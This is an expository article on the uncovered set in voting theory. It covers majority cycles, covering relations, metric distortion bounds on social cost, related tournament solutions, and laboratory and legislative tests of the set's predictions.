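# The uncovered set in voting and the social cost of its candidates

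## Majority votes, distance and social cost

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision, such as who becomes president, where a town builds a school, or which version of a bill passes. A majority vote settles a choice between two options. When there are more, the group can hold a majority vote between every two of them, but there may be no option that beats all the others. The uncovered set is one response to this problem. It contains every candidate who beats each rival in a majority vote, either directly or by beating a third candidate who beats that rival. The idea is several decades old, but newer work, mostly by computer scientists, measures how good such a candidate is for the voters by comparing how far the voters are from the winner with how far they are from the candidate who would have suited them best.

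### Three voters and a cycle

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose there are three voters and three candidates, A, B and C. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A.

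This is a Condorcet cycle. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a majority vote. An election has at most one Condorcet winner (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015, *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*), and it may have none. The three-voter election has none, because each candidate loses a majority vote to another candidate.

The majority tournament has a point for each candidate and, between every two candidates, an arrow from the winner of their majority vote to the loser. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 arrows. An even number of voters can produce a tie, in which case *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (Munagala and Wang, 2019) lets the single arrow point either way. A Condorcet winner is a point that no arrow enters. In the three-voter election, the tournament is a triangle whose arrows form a cycle.

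David McGarvey proved in 1953 that every possible pattern of arrows, including those with cycles of this kind, arises from some set of rankings. Later work found that this takes few voters, with the number needed growing a little more slowly than the number of candidates. A rule based on majority votes therefore has to be defined for every tournament.

### What information a rule may use

A voting rule takes votes and returns a winner. In 1977 the theorist Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules into three classes by how much of the voters' rankings they use. Majority-only rules, or C1 rules, use only the arrows of the majority tournament. Margin rules, or C2 rules, use the share of voters who prefer each candidate to each other candidate. Ranking rules may use every voter's complete ranking.

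A C1 rule uses only the winner of each pairwise vote, so it has to treat a 51–49 win for A over B the same as a 99–1 win. A C2 rule also uses the vote shares, but different sets of rankings can produce the same shares. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is then a tie. Every pairwise vote is also a tie if the two rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B. No C2 rule can tell these two elections apart, although both voters put B in the middle in the first and A in the middle in the second.

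The coarser records are easier to collect and audit. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* that the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of candidates, while the number of possible rankings grows exponentially. Ten candidates form 45 pairs but can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. A pollster can also estimate the shares by asking randomly chosen voters about pairs, without collecting a full ranking from anyone.

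### Voters and candidates as points

In the three-voter cycle, the rankings alone give no reason to favour any candidate, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three rankings. How strongly the voters feel could separate the candidates, but ballots seldom record that. Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, doubts that letting voters express this in numbers would help much, since it is not clear that they could work the numbers out accurately.

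In *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (2015), Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proposed a way to reason about how strongly voters feel without asking them. In their model, every voter and candidate is a point in a metric space, a set of points with a distance d between each pair. Distances are never negative, are the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means that going from x to z through a third point y is never shorter than going directly. Two people may share a point. The distance from a voter to a candidate represents how much they disagree, such as the gap between them on a left–right scale or the number of issues on which they differ. Each voter ranks nearer candidates ahead of farther ones and may rank equally distant candidates in either order. The voting rule receives the rankings but not the distances.

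The model places no limit on how people may vote, because every set of rankings fits some metric. One such metric puts each voter at distance 1 + k/m from the candidate they rank k-th, and every other pair of points at distance 2. This produces the required rankings, and the triangle inequality holds because all distances lie between 1 and 2, so any two add up to at least 2. This freedom depends on allowing any metric space. If the points had to lie on a line, a Condorcet winner would always exist, as Anshelevich and Postl observe, and the three-voter cycle could not occur.

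What the metric does restrict is the strength of preferences across voters. Apply the triangle inequality twice, for two voters v and w and two candidates A and B, and the result is

$$d(v,A) \le d(v,B) + d(w,B) + d(w,A).$$

If voter v is close to candidate B, and voter w is close to both A and B, then v cannot be far from A. So when one voter is close to both candidates, A cannot be much worse than B for any other voter. Kempe uses only this inequality, because distances between two voters or between two candidates don't affect the cost of an outcome. Without a link like this between voters, the guarantees are much weaker. When each voter's utilities only have to add up to one, the worst-case loss of even the best deterministic rule grows with the square of the number of candidates, according to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues,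 2021).

### Social cost and metric distortion

The social cost of a candidate X is the sum of the distances from all n voters to X:

$$SC(X) = \sum_{v} d(v, X).$$

The best candidate, or optimum, is the one with the lowest social cost. Adding up distances assumes that a unit of distance means the same for every voter. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2017), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, acknowledge and make this assumption. They also give one set of distances that fits the three-voter cycle. Voter 3 is at the same point as C, voter 1 is one unit from each candidate, and voter 2 is one unit from B and from C. Every other distance is the length of the shortest route along these links.

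| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (ranks A, B, C) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 2 (ranks B, C, A) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 (ranks C, A, B) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Social cost | 6 | 4 | 2 |

A rule that elects A on these ballots picks a candidate with three times the social cost of C. By symmetry, A is the best candidate under other distances that are equally consistent with the ballots, so the mistake cannot be detected from the ballots alone. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that for any rankings and any candidate X, some metric consistent with the rankings makes X optimal, unless there is another candidate whom every voter prefers to X.

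Since no rule can be sure of finding the optimum, the sensible thing to ask is how badly it can miss. The metric distortion of a rule f is the worst ratio between the social cost of its winner and the lowest social cost, over all elections and all distances that fit the votes:

$$\text{distortion}(f) = \sup_{\text{rankings}} \ \sup_{d \text{ that fits}} \ \frac{SC(\text{winner})}{\min_{X} SC(X)}.$$

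Here "sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks a candidate with the minimum social cost, and a distortion of 5 means that its winner's social cost is never more than five times the minimum. Kempe suggests picturing an adversary who waits until the rule has named its winner, then chooses the distances that make that winner look as bad as possible while remaining consistent with the ballots. This standard is pessimistic, but it requires no assumption about where voters usually stand.

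### From a vote share to a bound on cost

One short lemma, also due to Anshelevich and colleagues, turns a pairwise vote into a bound on cost. If a share p of the voters prefers A to B, with p greater than zero, then

$$SC(A) \le \left(\frac{2}{p} - 1\right) SC(B).$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. Write D for the distance between A and B. A voter who prefers A to B is at least as close to A as to B. The distance D is at most d(v, A) + d(v, B), hence at most 2d(v, B), so this voter is at least D/2 away from B. There are pn such voters, and together they contribute at least pnD/2 to the cost of B. Therefore

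$$D \le \frac{2\,SC(B)}{pn}.$$

Now compare the two costs voter by voter. Those who prefer A pay no more for A than for B. Each of the remaining (1 − p)n voters could reach A by way of B, so A costs such a voter at most D more than B does. Adding up gives

$$SC(A) \le SC(B) + (1-p)\,nD \le SC(B)\left(1 + \frac{2(1-p)}{p}\right),$$

and the last bracket equals 2/p − 1.

The bound is 1 when everybody prefers A, 2 when two thirds do, and 3 at an even split. It rises to 7 at a quarter and 19 at a tenth. More than half the voters prefer a Condorcet winner to any given rival, including the optimal candidate, so its social cost is less than three times the minimum. The lemma also bounds the social cost of a plurality winner, the candidate with the most first places. With n voters and m candidates, a plurality winner has at least n/m first places, so at least 1/m of the voters prefer it to any given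 rival, and its social cost is at most 2m − 1 times the minimum. Anshelevich and colleagues found elections that come arbitrarily close to that figure, so with ten candidates, plurality can elect one with about nineteen times the minimum social cost.

The lemma gives the best possible bound when only p is known. An example in Ye (2026), *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, attains it. The example puts B at 0 and A at 1 on a line, with a share p of the voters at the midpoint and the rest at 0. The midpoint voters are equally far from both candidates, so they may rank A first. The average distance is p/2 to B and 1 − p/2 to A, which is 2/p − 1 times as large.

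### Why no deterministic rule beats 3

A deterministic rule always returns the same winner for the same ballots. Anshelevich and colleagues used an election with two candidates, X and W, to show that no such rule has a distortion below 3. Half the voters prefer X and half prefer W. Suppose the rule elects W; the argument is the same if it elects X, with the names swapped.

The half of the voters who prefer X can stand exactly at X, at distance 2 from W. The half who prefer W can stand almost midway between the two, at distance 1 + ε from X and 1 − ε from W, where ε is a tiny positive number. The social cost of X is then (1 + ε)n/2, and that of W is 2n/2 + (1 − ε)n/2 = (3 − ε)n/2. With ε = 0.01 the ratio is 2.99/1.01, or about 2.96, and it approaches 3 as ε shrinks. X's supporters have a strong preference and W's supporters a very slight one, but the ballots would be the same if the strengths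 were reversed.

Full rankings don't help here, because with two candidates a ranking gives the same information as a pairwise vote. The example needs only points on a line, and the tie isn't essential. If 51 of 101 voters prefer W, a rule that follows the majority can still choose a candidate with 302/102 times the optimal social cost, again about 2.96, and a rule that goes against the majority can do worse. Tossing a coin between X and W would lower the expected ratio in the tied example to 2, so the limit of 3 applies only to deterministic rules.

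With two candidates, electing the majority's choice is as good as a deterministic rule can get, and the same is true of electing the Condorcet winner in larger elections that have one. Without a Condorcet winner, every candidate loses to some other candidate, who may be the optimum. If the loss is heavy, the lemma alone gives only a weak bound. For example, if one voter in a hundred prefers the elected candidate to the optimum, the bound is 199.

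The three-voter cycle suggests that voters' rankings of a candidate who is neither the winner nor the optimum can tighten the lemma's bound. Only voter 1 prefers A to C, so p is 1/3 and the lemma allows A's social cost to be up to five times C's. But Goel and colleagues report that no distances consistent with those ballots give a ratio above 3, the ratio in the table. To reach 5, voters 2 and 3 would both have to be located at C. Voter 2 prefers B to C, so B would have to be there too. Voter 3, however, prefers A to B, so B would have to be at least as far from C as A is, which is a contradiction.

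## What the uncovered set is

In the three-voter cycle, A loses to C but beats B, and B beats C. Similarly, whenever a member of the uncovered set loses to a candidate, it beats someone who beats that candidate. The usual definition starts instead with a reason for excluding a candidate.

### Covering

Candidate X covers candidate Y if X beats Y and also beats every candidate that Y beats. Someone who knows only which candidate wins each pairwise majority vote then has no reason to elect Y over X. The uncovered set contains the candidates that no other candidate covers. Without ties, the requirement that X beats Y follows from the rest of the definition of covering, because if Y beat X, then X would have to beat itself.

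In an example election, three voters rank four candidates. The first ranks them A, B, C, D, the second D, A, B, C, and the third B, C, D, A. All three prefer B to C, and the vote on every other pair is two to one.

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | D |
| B | C, D | A |
| C | D | A, B |
| D | A | B, C |

B covers C because B beats C and also beats D, the only candidate C beats. A beats C too but does not cover it, because A does not beat D. No candidate other than C is covered, so the uncovered set is {A, B, D}. D is uncovered even though it has only one win, like C, because covering depends on whom a candidate beats. D beats A, and neither B nor C does, so neither of them covers D.

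A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four candidates lie on one majority cycle. Looking for cycles would therefore not have separated C from the rest.

### Two arrows at most

A candidate is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other candidate by one or two arrows of the majority tournament. If Y is uncovered and loses to X, then X does not cover Y, so Y beats some Z that X does not beat. There are no ties, so Z beats X, and Y reaches X through Z. Conversely, if X covers Y, then X beats both Y and every candidate that Y beats, so Y cannot reach X in one or two arrows.

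In the election above, D reaches B and C through A. C beats only D, and D loses to B, so C's shortest path to B is three arrows long, through D and then A.

Graph theorists call a candidate a king if it reaches all others in one or two arrows, so the kings of a tournament are its uncovered candidates. The two-arrow route also limits the social cost of an uncovered candidate to five times the optimum.

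Moulin (1986) turns this into a calculation. Write the tournament as a square table of numbers, with a 1 where the row candidate beats the column candidate, a 1 all along the diagonal, and 0 elsewhere. Multiply the table by itself as a matrix. The uncovered candidates are those whose rows in the product contain no zero. For the four candidates this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3&2\\1&1&2&3\\1&0&1&2\\2&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

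The only zero stands in C's row and B's column, which is the covering found above.

### Why someone is always uncovered

Covering is transitive, so unlike majority preference it can't form cycles. Suppose X covers Y and Y covers Z. X beats everything Y beats, including Z. Y beats everything Z beats, so X does too. Therefore X covers Z.

The uncovered set is never empty, and each candidate outside it is covered by one of its members. To see why, suppose we start from any candidate and keep moving to one that covers the current candidate, for as long as one exists. A covering candidate has all the wins of the candidate it covers, plus a win over that candidate, so each move leads to a candidate with more wins. No candidate has more than m − 1 wins, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only at an uncovered candidate. Covering is transitive, so this last candidate covers every candidate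 before it.

The same count applies to the Copeland rule, which elects a candidate with the most majority wins. Every Copeland winner is uncovered, because any candidate who covered one would have even more wins. In the worked election, the Copeland winners are A and B, with two wins each, but D is also uncovered, so the uncovered set can be larger than the set of Copeland winners. Counting all the wins is one way to find an uncovered candidate, but other ways need far fewer majority votes.

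Any candidate who loses to at least one other loses to an uncovered candidate, a fact Moulin uses in a proof. Let A be a candidate who loses, and consider the group of candidates who beat A. Some candidate W is uncovered within that group, so W reaches everyone else in it in at most two arrows. W also beats A, and A beats everyone outside the group, so W reaches those candidates in two arrows through A. Hence W is uncovered in the whole election.

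### Hens, committees and axioms

The result about Copeland winners appeared first in biology. A flock of hens is a tournament because one bird of each pair has the right to peck the other, and these rights can form a cycle, as majority votes can. Landau (1953), in *On dominance relations and the structure of animal societies*, gave the condition for a list of win counts to come from a tournament. Arora and Kumar (2026), in *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, credit Landau with introducing kings and with proving that an individual who dominates the most others is a king. That is why some authors call the uncovered set the Landau set.

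Fishburn (1977) and the political scientist Nicholas Miller (1980) independently introduced the idea into the theory of voting. In Fishburn's definition, X eliminates Y when everyone who beats X also beats Y. In Miller's, X covers Y when X beats everyone whom Y beats. Without ties the two definitions are equivalent, because every other candidate either beats X or loses to X. Theorems on majority cycles had suggested that decisions could "wander all over the place", as Miller (2006) recalls in *In Search of the Uncovered Set*, but actual political choices seemed much more stable. This puzzle led Miller to look for some order within majority preference itself, and the uncovered set came out of that search.

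Moulin then asked which principles lead to the set. He considered rules that pick winners from any group of candidates, and imposed four conditions. Renaming the candidates must rename the winners in the same way. The winners from a group may depend only on the majority votes within that group. If the group has a Condorcet winner, the rule must pick that candidate alone. Under the last condition, expansion, a candidate who wins in each of two groups must also win in the two combined. The uncovered set meets all four conditions, and any other rule that meets them must pick every uncovered candidate and possibly more.

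Candidate D in the worked election shows how the proof goes. D is the Condorcet winner in the pair {A, D}. D, A and B form a cycle, and so do D, A and C. In a three-way cycle the candidates differ only in their names, so the rule has to pick all three. D therefore wins in {A, D}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}, and by expansion D wins in the full election. The same argument works for every uncovered candidate, because the two-arrow routes provide such a pair or cycle for each of its rivals.

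Any rule that sometimes picks fewer candidates than the uncovered set has to break one of the conditions. The Copeland rule breaks expansion. D ties for first place in both three-way cycles, where every candidate has one win, but has too few wins to be chosen when all four candidates stand. Whether this counts against the Copeland rule depends on how appealing one finds expansion. The reverse principle, that a winner in a large group should still win in any smaller group that includes them, is too much to ask. Moulin shows that no rule can satisfy it while always picking a Condorcet winner alone and looking only at votes within the group. This is because every candidate in a three-way cycle loses to one of the others, who is the Condorcet winner when only those two stand.

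### What membership guarantees

A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate and so covers them all, which makes it the only member of the uncovered set. Conversely, if the set has a single member, that member covers all the other candidates and therefore beats them. The set never has exactly two members. If it consisted of A and B, with A beating B, then A could not be a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner would be the only member. But any candidate who is not a Condorcet winner loses to some uncovered candidate, and the only other uncovered candidate is B, which A beats.

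Beyond this, the uncovered set has no fixed pattern. Moulin shows that any tournament without a Condorcet winner can be the uncovered set of a larger one. For each candidate X, he adds a double that beats X and loses to all the other original candidates. The doubles beat one another just as their originals do. The uncovered set of the larger tournament is then exactly the original candidates.

The uncovered set also never contains a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. Suppose all voters prefer X to Y. Any majority that ranks Y above Z also ranks X above Z, so X beats everyone whom Y beats, and X covers Y. In the worked election, B covers C for this reason, since all three voters rank C below B. In *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein report a stronger result from 2014. A rule that chooses a set of winners from the majority tournament alone avoids all such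 candidates if and only if it always chooses from within the uncovered set.

Adding a candidate who is outside the uncovered set can bring another candidate into it. Suppose other voters produce the same four-candidate tournament, but without unanimity for B over C, and a fifth candidate E enters who beats B and loses to A, C and D. Brandt and colleagues use this tournament as an example. A covers E, so E is outside the uncovered set. But C now reaches B through E, so C is uncovered. Deleting E and applying the definition again removes C, so a second application can shrink the set further.

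### Larger and smaller sets

The top cycle, or Smith set, is another way of choosing from a tournament. It is the smallest group of candidates whose members all beat everyone outside it. Equivalently, it consists of the candidates who can reach every other candidate by following any number of arrows. Members of the uncovered set can reach every other candidate by following at most two, so the uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle.

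The uncovered set can be much smaller than the top cycle. Suppose the candidates are numbered from 1 to m, and each beats all those with higher numbers, except that m beats 1. The top cycle contains every candidate, because 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on up to m, which beats 1. The uncovered set is {1, 2, m}, however large m is. The top cycle can even contain a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate. Moulin illustrates this with an election from Fishburn's 1977 paper, which is the worked election above with the candidates renamed.

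The Banks set, which Jeffrey Banks proposed in 1985, lies inside the uncovered set. A chain is a group of candidates that majority votes rank without any cycle. A candidate belongs to the Banks set if it is at the top of some chain and no candidate beats every member of that chain. These are also the candidates who can win, for some order of voting, when a committee votes on options one after another and its members take the later rounds into account. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) shows how similar the two sets are. An uncovered candidate and those it beats form a group with a Condorcet winner, and no larger group that contains this one has a Condorcet winner. Applying the same test to groups without cycles gives the Banks set.

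The minimal covering set addresses the problem that E caused. A group of candidates is a covering set if any outside candidate added to it is covered within the enlarged group. Bhaskar Dutta proved in 1988 that each tournament has a unique smallest covering set, and that it lies inside the uncovered set. With E in the election, the minimal covering set is {A, B, D}. C is excluded because B covers it within {A, B, C, D}.

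The bipartisan set is defined by a game in which two parties each put forward a candidate, and the party whose candidate wins the majority vote wins. In a tournament this game has exactly one best randomized strategy, and the bipartisan set contains the candidates that it picks with positive probability. The set lies inside the minimal covering set. In both elections here, the best strategy picks A, B and D with probability one third each.

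| Set | Four candidates | With E added |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E |
| Uncovered set | A, B, D | A, B, C, D |
| Banks set | A, B, D | A, B, C, D |
| Minimal covering set | A, B, D | A, B, D |
| Bipartisan set | A, B, D | A, B, D |
| Copeland winners | A, B | A |

The Banks set is the same as the uncovered set in both columns, but Brandt and colleagues give a tournament of seven candidates in which the Banks set is smaller. The Banks set and the minimal covering set always share at least one candidate, but neither always contains the other.

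A Copeland winner can lose to every other member of the uncovered set. Moulin constructed a tournament of thirteen candidates, four strong and nine weak, whose uncovered set consists of the four strong candidates. One of them beats all nine weak candidates but loses to the other three strong ones. It is the Copeland winner because it has the most wins, nine, while the other three have eight each. With twelve candidates or fewer, at least one Copeland winner always belongs to the top cycle within the uncovered set.

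### How few candidates it may exclude

In many tournaments the uncovered set contains every candidate, so it does not narrow the choice. The three-voter cycle is one example. Another is any tournament in which an odd number of candidates are arranged in a circle and each beats the half of the others that follow it. All the candidates then have the same number of wins, so they are all Copeland winners and therefore uncovered.

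Such tournaments are not exceptional. Suppose a fair coin decides the direction of each arrow. For Y to cover X, Y must beat X, which has probability 1/2, and none of the other m − 2 candidates may give X a two-arrow route to Y. Each of them provides a route with probability 1/4. Counting all ordered pairs, the expected number of coverings is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{m-2}.$$

This expected number is about 4.5 with ten candidates, 0.14 with thirty and 0.0012 with fifty. The probability that any candidate is excluded cannot exceed it, so with fifty candidates the uncovered set leaves someone out in at most about one case in 800.

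Fey (2007), in *Choosing from a large tournament*, proved the same for the smaller Banks set, which contains every candidate with probability approaching one as the number of candidates grows. Miller objected in 1980 that the top cycle may leave the choice "not narrowed down at all", and the theorem extends this objection to the uncovered set, which he proposed instead. The minimal covering set also contains every candidate with probability approaching one, while the bipartisan set, according to Brandt and colleagues, keeps half the candidates on average when their number is odd. The set of Copeland winners is almost always smaller than the full list, but Fey warns against reading much into that. The best and second-best win counts in a large random tournament are usually close, so a Copeland winner is usually not clearly better than the runner-up.

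How much this matters for elections depends on whether their majority votes resemble independent coin tosses. They probably don't, because voters' opinions have structure. Brandt and colleagues cite evidence that real elections are likely to have a Condorcet winner, in which case the uncovered set contains only that candidate. The weakness is serious mainly when there are many options and no common pattern in how people rank them.

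### Ties

Everything so far assumes that no majority vote ends in a tie. Ties can occur when the number of voters is even or some voters are indifferent between candidates, and definitions that agree without ties can then give different results. *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller, 2006) lists ten definitions. Suppose X ties with everyone, V beats Y, and Y beats Z. Fishburn's definition compares which candidates beat X and which beat Y. Nobody beats X, while V beats Y, so it eliminates Y. Another definition compares which candidates X and Y each beat. X beats nobody, while Y beats Z, so it eliminates X.

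Miller regards the version by the political scientist Richard McKelvey (1986) as the most authoritative. It requires both comparisons and a win, so X covers Y only if X beats Y, everyone who beats X also beats Y, and X beats everyone whom Y beats. Under this definition, neither X nor Y in the example covers the other. Duggan compares five versions of the uncovered set and finds that four are non-empty under very general conditions, while the fifth, the shallow uncovered set, may be empty.

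A more inclusive definition allows each tie to be settled in either direction and keeps every candidate who is uncovered under at least one way of settling them all. Brandt and colleagues report that this gives the largest of the sets in Duggan's survey. It also fits Munagala and Wang's convention for ties. Once every tie has an arrow, the two-arrow property and the proofs above hold unchanged.

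## The uncovered set in policy space and in committee experiments

Tournament theory starts from a short list of options, but a legislature writing a budget chooses from a continuum, where majority cycles can include almost any policy a member could propose. Political scientists took up the uncovered set largely to learn where in that continuum majority voting would end up.

### Majority rule in a plane

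*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) sets out the standard framework. Each voter prefers the closer of two policies, as in the metric model, but here every point in the space is a policy, and a voter's position is called their ideal point. On a line with an odd number of voters, the median voter's ideal point beats every other point. In a plane, such a point exists only if the ideal points balance around it almost perfectly.

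Suppose three voters stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from its centre, and prefer policies closer to them. The current policy is the centre. The two voters at the base are equally far from the centre and its mirror image below the base, so both prefer a point just short of that image, and they outvote the third voter. The two voters on the left side can then move the policy across their side in the same way, followed by the two on the right side. After these three votes, each won by two to one, the policy is about 5.3 units from the centre, and every voter is worse off than at the start.

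McKelvey in 1976 and Norman Schofield in 1978 proved that this is the normal condition of majority rule in two or more dimensions, where a chain of majority votes can lead from almost anywhere to almost anywhere else. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1980 that politics had no equilibria to predict. One explanation was that actual legislatures are more stable because of their rules, which may, for instance, allow a vote on only one issue at a time. Riker objected that members also choose the rules by voting. *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* argues that predictions based on rules may depend on fine details such as the bargaining protocol. The uncovered set was attractive because it depends only on preferences.

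### The yolk and McKelvey's bound

A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. In the triangle, the median lines are the three sides and every line from a corner through the opposite side, so the yolk is the inscribed circle, with radius 1. If all median lines meet at one point, the radius is zero and that point beats every other point. The radius r therefore measures how far the ideal points are from this arrangement.

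Take two points x and y, and the median line at right angles to the line joining them. With an odd number of voters, the majority prefers whichever point is closer to that median line. The median line comes within r of the yolk's centre c. Now write |x| and |y| for the distances of the two points from c. Measured from c in the direction from x to y, the midpoint between them lies at

$$\frac{|y|^2-|x|^2}{2\,|y-x|} \;\ge\; \frac{|y|-|x|}{2},$$

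where the inequality holds for |y| > |x| because the distance |y − x| is at most |x| + |y|. If y is more than 2r farther from c than x is, the midpoint lies beyond the median line, and x wins. Miller calls this the 2r rule.

Applying the rule twice gives the theorem in McKelvey (1986), *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice*, that the uncovered set lies within distance 4r of the yolk's centre c. Suppose y is more than 4r from c, and let z be any point that y beats. If z were within 2r of c, it would be more than 2r closer to c than y is and would therefore beat y, a contradiction. So z is more than 2r from c, and c beats z. Since c also beats y, c covers y.

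The bound is loose. In the triangle example, it allows a circle of radius 4, which has almost ten times the triangle's area. The uncovered set also lies within the Pareto set, the policies that no rival beats unanimously. Here both sets are the whole triangle. Miller found in computer experiments with fifteen or more voters that the boundary of the uncovered set usually lies 2r to 2.5r from the centre, or about 3r when most ideal points are on the outer edge. Craig Tovey had proved in 1990 that the expected yolk radius shrinks to zero as voters are added, if their ideal points are drawn at random from a centred distribution.

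So a large and evenly spread electorate should have a tiny uncovered set, but a polarised legislature need not. William Bianco, Ivan Jeliazkov and Itai Sened mapped the set for the US House of Representatives in 2004. It was larger than earlier work had led them to expect and closer to the majority party than to the minority party, and small changes in the parties' sizes could move it considerably. Bhattacharya, Brosi and Ciardiello (2018) show by example that with an even number of voters the uncovered set may differ from the core, the set of unbeaten points, although the two coincide for odd numbers whenever the core is non-empty.

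### Why voting might end there

McKelvey's more ambitious claim was that the choice of institution may not matter much. He showed that equilibrium behaviour leads to uncovered outcomes in three settings: two candidates competing for a large electorate, a small committee whose members form coalitions, and a legislature whose members propose the options and vote strategically on them.

In the simplest case, with two candidates, a candidate with a covered platform would never do worse, and could do better, by switching to a platform that covers it.

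In a legislature, the argument depends on members looking ahead. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the committee votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, A would lose to C in the final vote but B would beat C. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between C and B. Voter 1, who likes A best and C least, votes for B, and B wins.

The winner on a longer agenda of this kind can be found by building a list, starting with the last option on the agenda. Each of the others, taken in reverse order, joins the list only if it beats everything already there, and the last to join wins. Suppose Y wins although X, also on the agenda, covers it. Y beats everything else on the list, so X, which beats Y and everything Y beats, must have joined when its turn came. If X joined before Y, Y could not have joined, because it loses to X, and if X joined after Y,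 Y was not the last to join. A covered option therefore cannot win while the option that covers it is on the agenda.

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast drew a different lesson from the same mathematics in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), concluding that the way a legislature builds its agenda does constrain majority outcomes. The two positions are compatible if the uncovered set is large, because the rules can then determine which part of it the group reaches. Rick Wilson's experiments, which Gary Miller describes in a chapter of Druckman, Green and colleagues' *Cambridge Handbook of Experimental Political Science*, suggest that the rules can have considerable influence. When committees voted on proposals in reverse order, so that the status quo came up last, eight of twelve ended at the status quo. When each new proposal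 faced the current winner instead, no committee ended there. Giving one member sole control of the agenda moved outcomes towards that member's ideal point.

McKelvey's argument also applies only to the institutions he analysed. According to the same chapter, little of the later work on legislative rules has checked whether the equilibria under those rules fall inside the uncovered set.

### Mapping the set and testing it

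McKelvey had noted that a computer could find the uncovered set by "brute force", and Bianco, Jeliazkov and Sened did this in 2004. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) describes their method, which replaces the plane with a grid of points. For each point x and each point y that beats it, the program looks for a point z that beats y and loses to x. If there is no such z, y covers x, and the program discards x. It then repeats the search on a finer grid among the points that remain.

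Once researchers could map the uncovered set, they could go back to old experiments. In the best known, from 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott asked committees of five students to choose a point in a plane. They assigned each student an ideal point, paid the student more the closer the outcome was to it, and put each proposal to a majority vote against the current winner. Some committees had a point that beat all others, and they settled near it. Others had none, and the chaos theorems led Fiorina and Plott to expect their choices to scatter, but the choices clustered. The two wondered whether "some unidentified theory is waiting to be discovered". Decades later, researchers found that the uncovered set contained 12 of the 15 outcomes from the committees without a winner.

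*A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2006) extended this reanalysis to other laboratory studies. In all, 93% of 272 experiments, by eight research teams, ended inside the set. Several of these experiments had spread the ideal points as widely as possible, which makes the uncovered set large, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Gary Miller concedes that this was perhaps an easy test.

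Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, therefore ran 103 sessions of their own, with ideal points clustered like those of parties in a legislature. Committees of five negotiated by computer, and groups of 35 used pen and paper with little or no communication. Each design had two arrangements of ideal points. A near miss is an outcome within one grid step of the uncovered set.

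| Group and arrangement | Sessions | Inside the set | Inside or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, first | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| Five members, second | 28 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
| 35 members, first | 25 | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) |
| 35 members, second | 22 | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) |

Of the two results for five-member committees, the perfect score in the first arrangement is the weaker evidence. The uncovered set filled about 64% of the Pareto set there, so committees that picked points at random from the Pareto set would have landed inside the uncovered set in about 18 of the 28 sessions. In the second arrangement it filled 18%, and random picks would have landed inside about five times, compared with the actual 17. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for the uncovered set, since almost any theory of compromise predicts outcomes near the middle.

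Of the 103 sessions, 65 ended strictly inside the uncovered set. In seven of the eleven misses in the second arrangement, three members with similar ideal points formed a bloc and imposed a policy that suited them, without having to bargain with the other two.

The researchers also tested a rival theory, that outcomes gather around the "strong point", the point that loses to the smallest area of alternatives. They divided the plane into four slices around it. If outcomes depended only on the strong point, each slice should have held about a quarter of them. Instead, slices that contained more of the uncovered set held more outcomes, a difference significant at the 0.01 level.

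Evidence from real legislatures also supports the uncovered set's predictions but is harder to weigh. When the US Senate amended an education bill in 1974, the policy moved from a liberal opening draft to a final version inside the Senate's uncovered set but outside the uncovered set of the majority party alone. Researchers in such studies estimate the positions of the senators and the bills, partly from the roll-call votes, so the prediction and the outcome are less independent than in a laboratory.

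### Fairness as a rival explanation

The centre of a committee's policy space is also where members tend to receive similar payoffs, so an outcome there may reflect fairness rather than strategy. Cheryl Eavey had already found signs of this in 1991. She kept the students' rankings from Fiorina and Plott's design but changed how steeply payments fell with distance, so that one region gave all five members a moderate sum. Outcomes moved towards that region, even though the uncovered set, which depends only on the rankings, had not changed.

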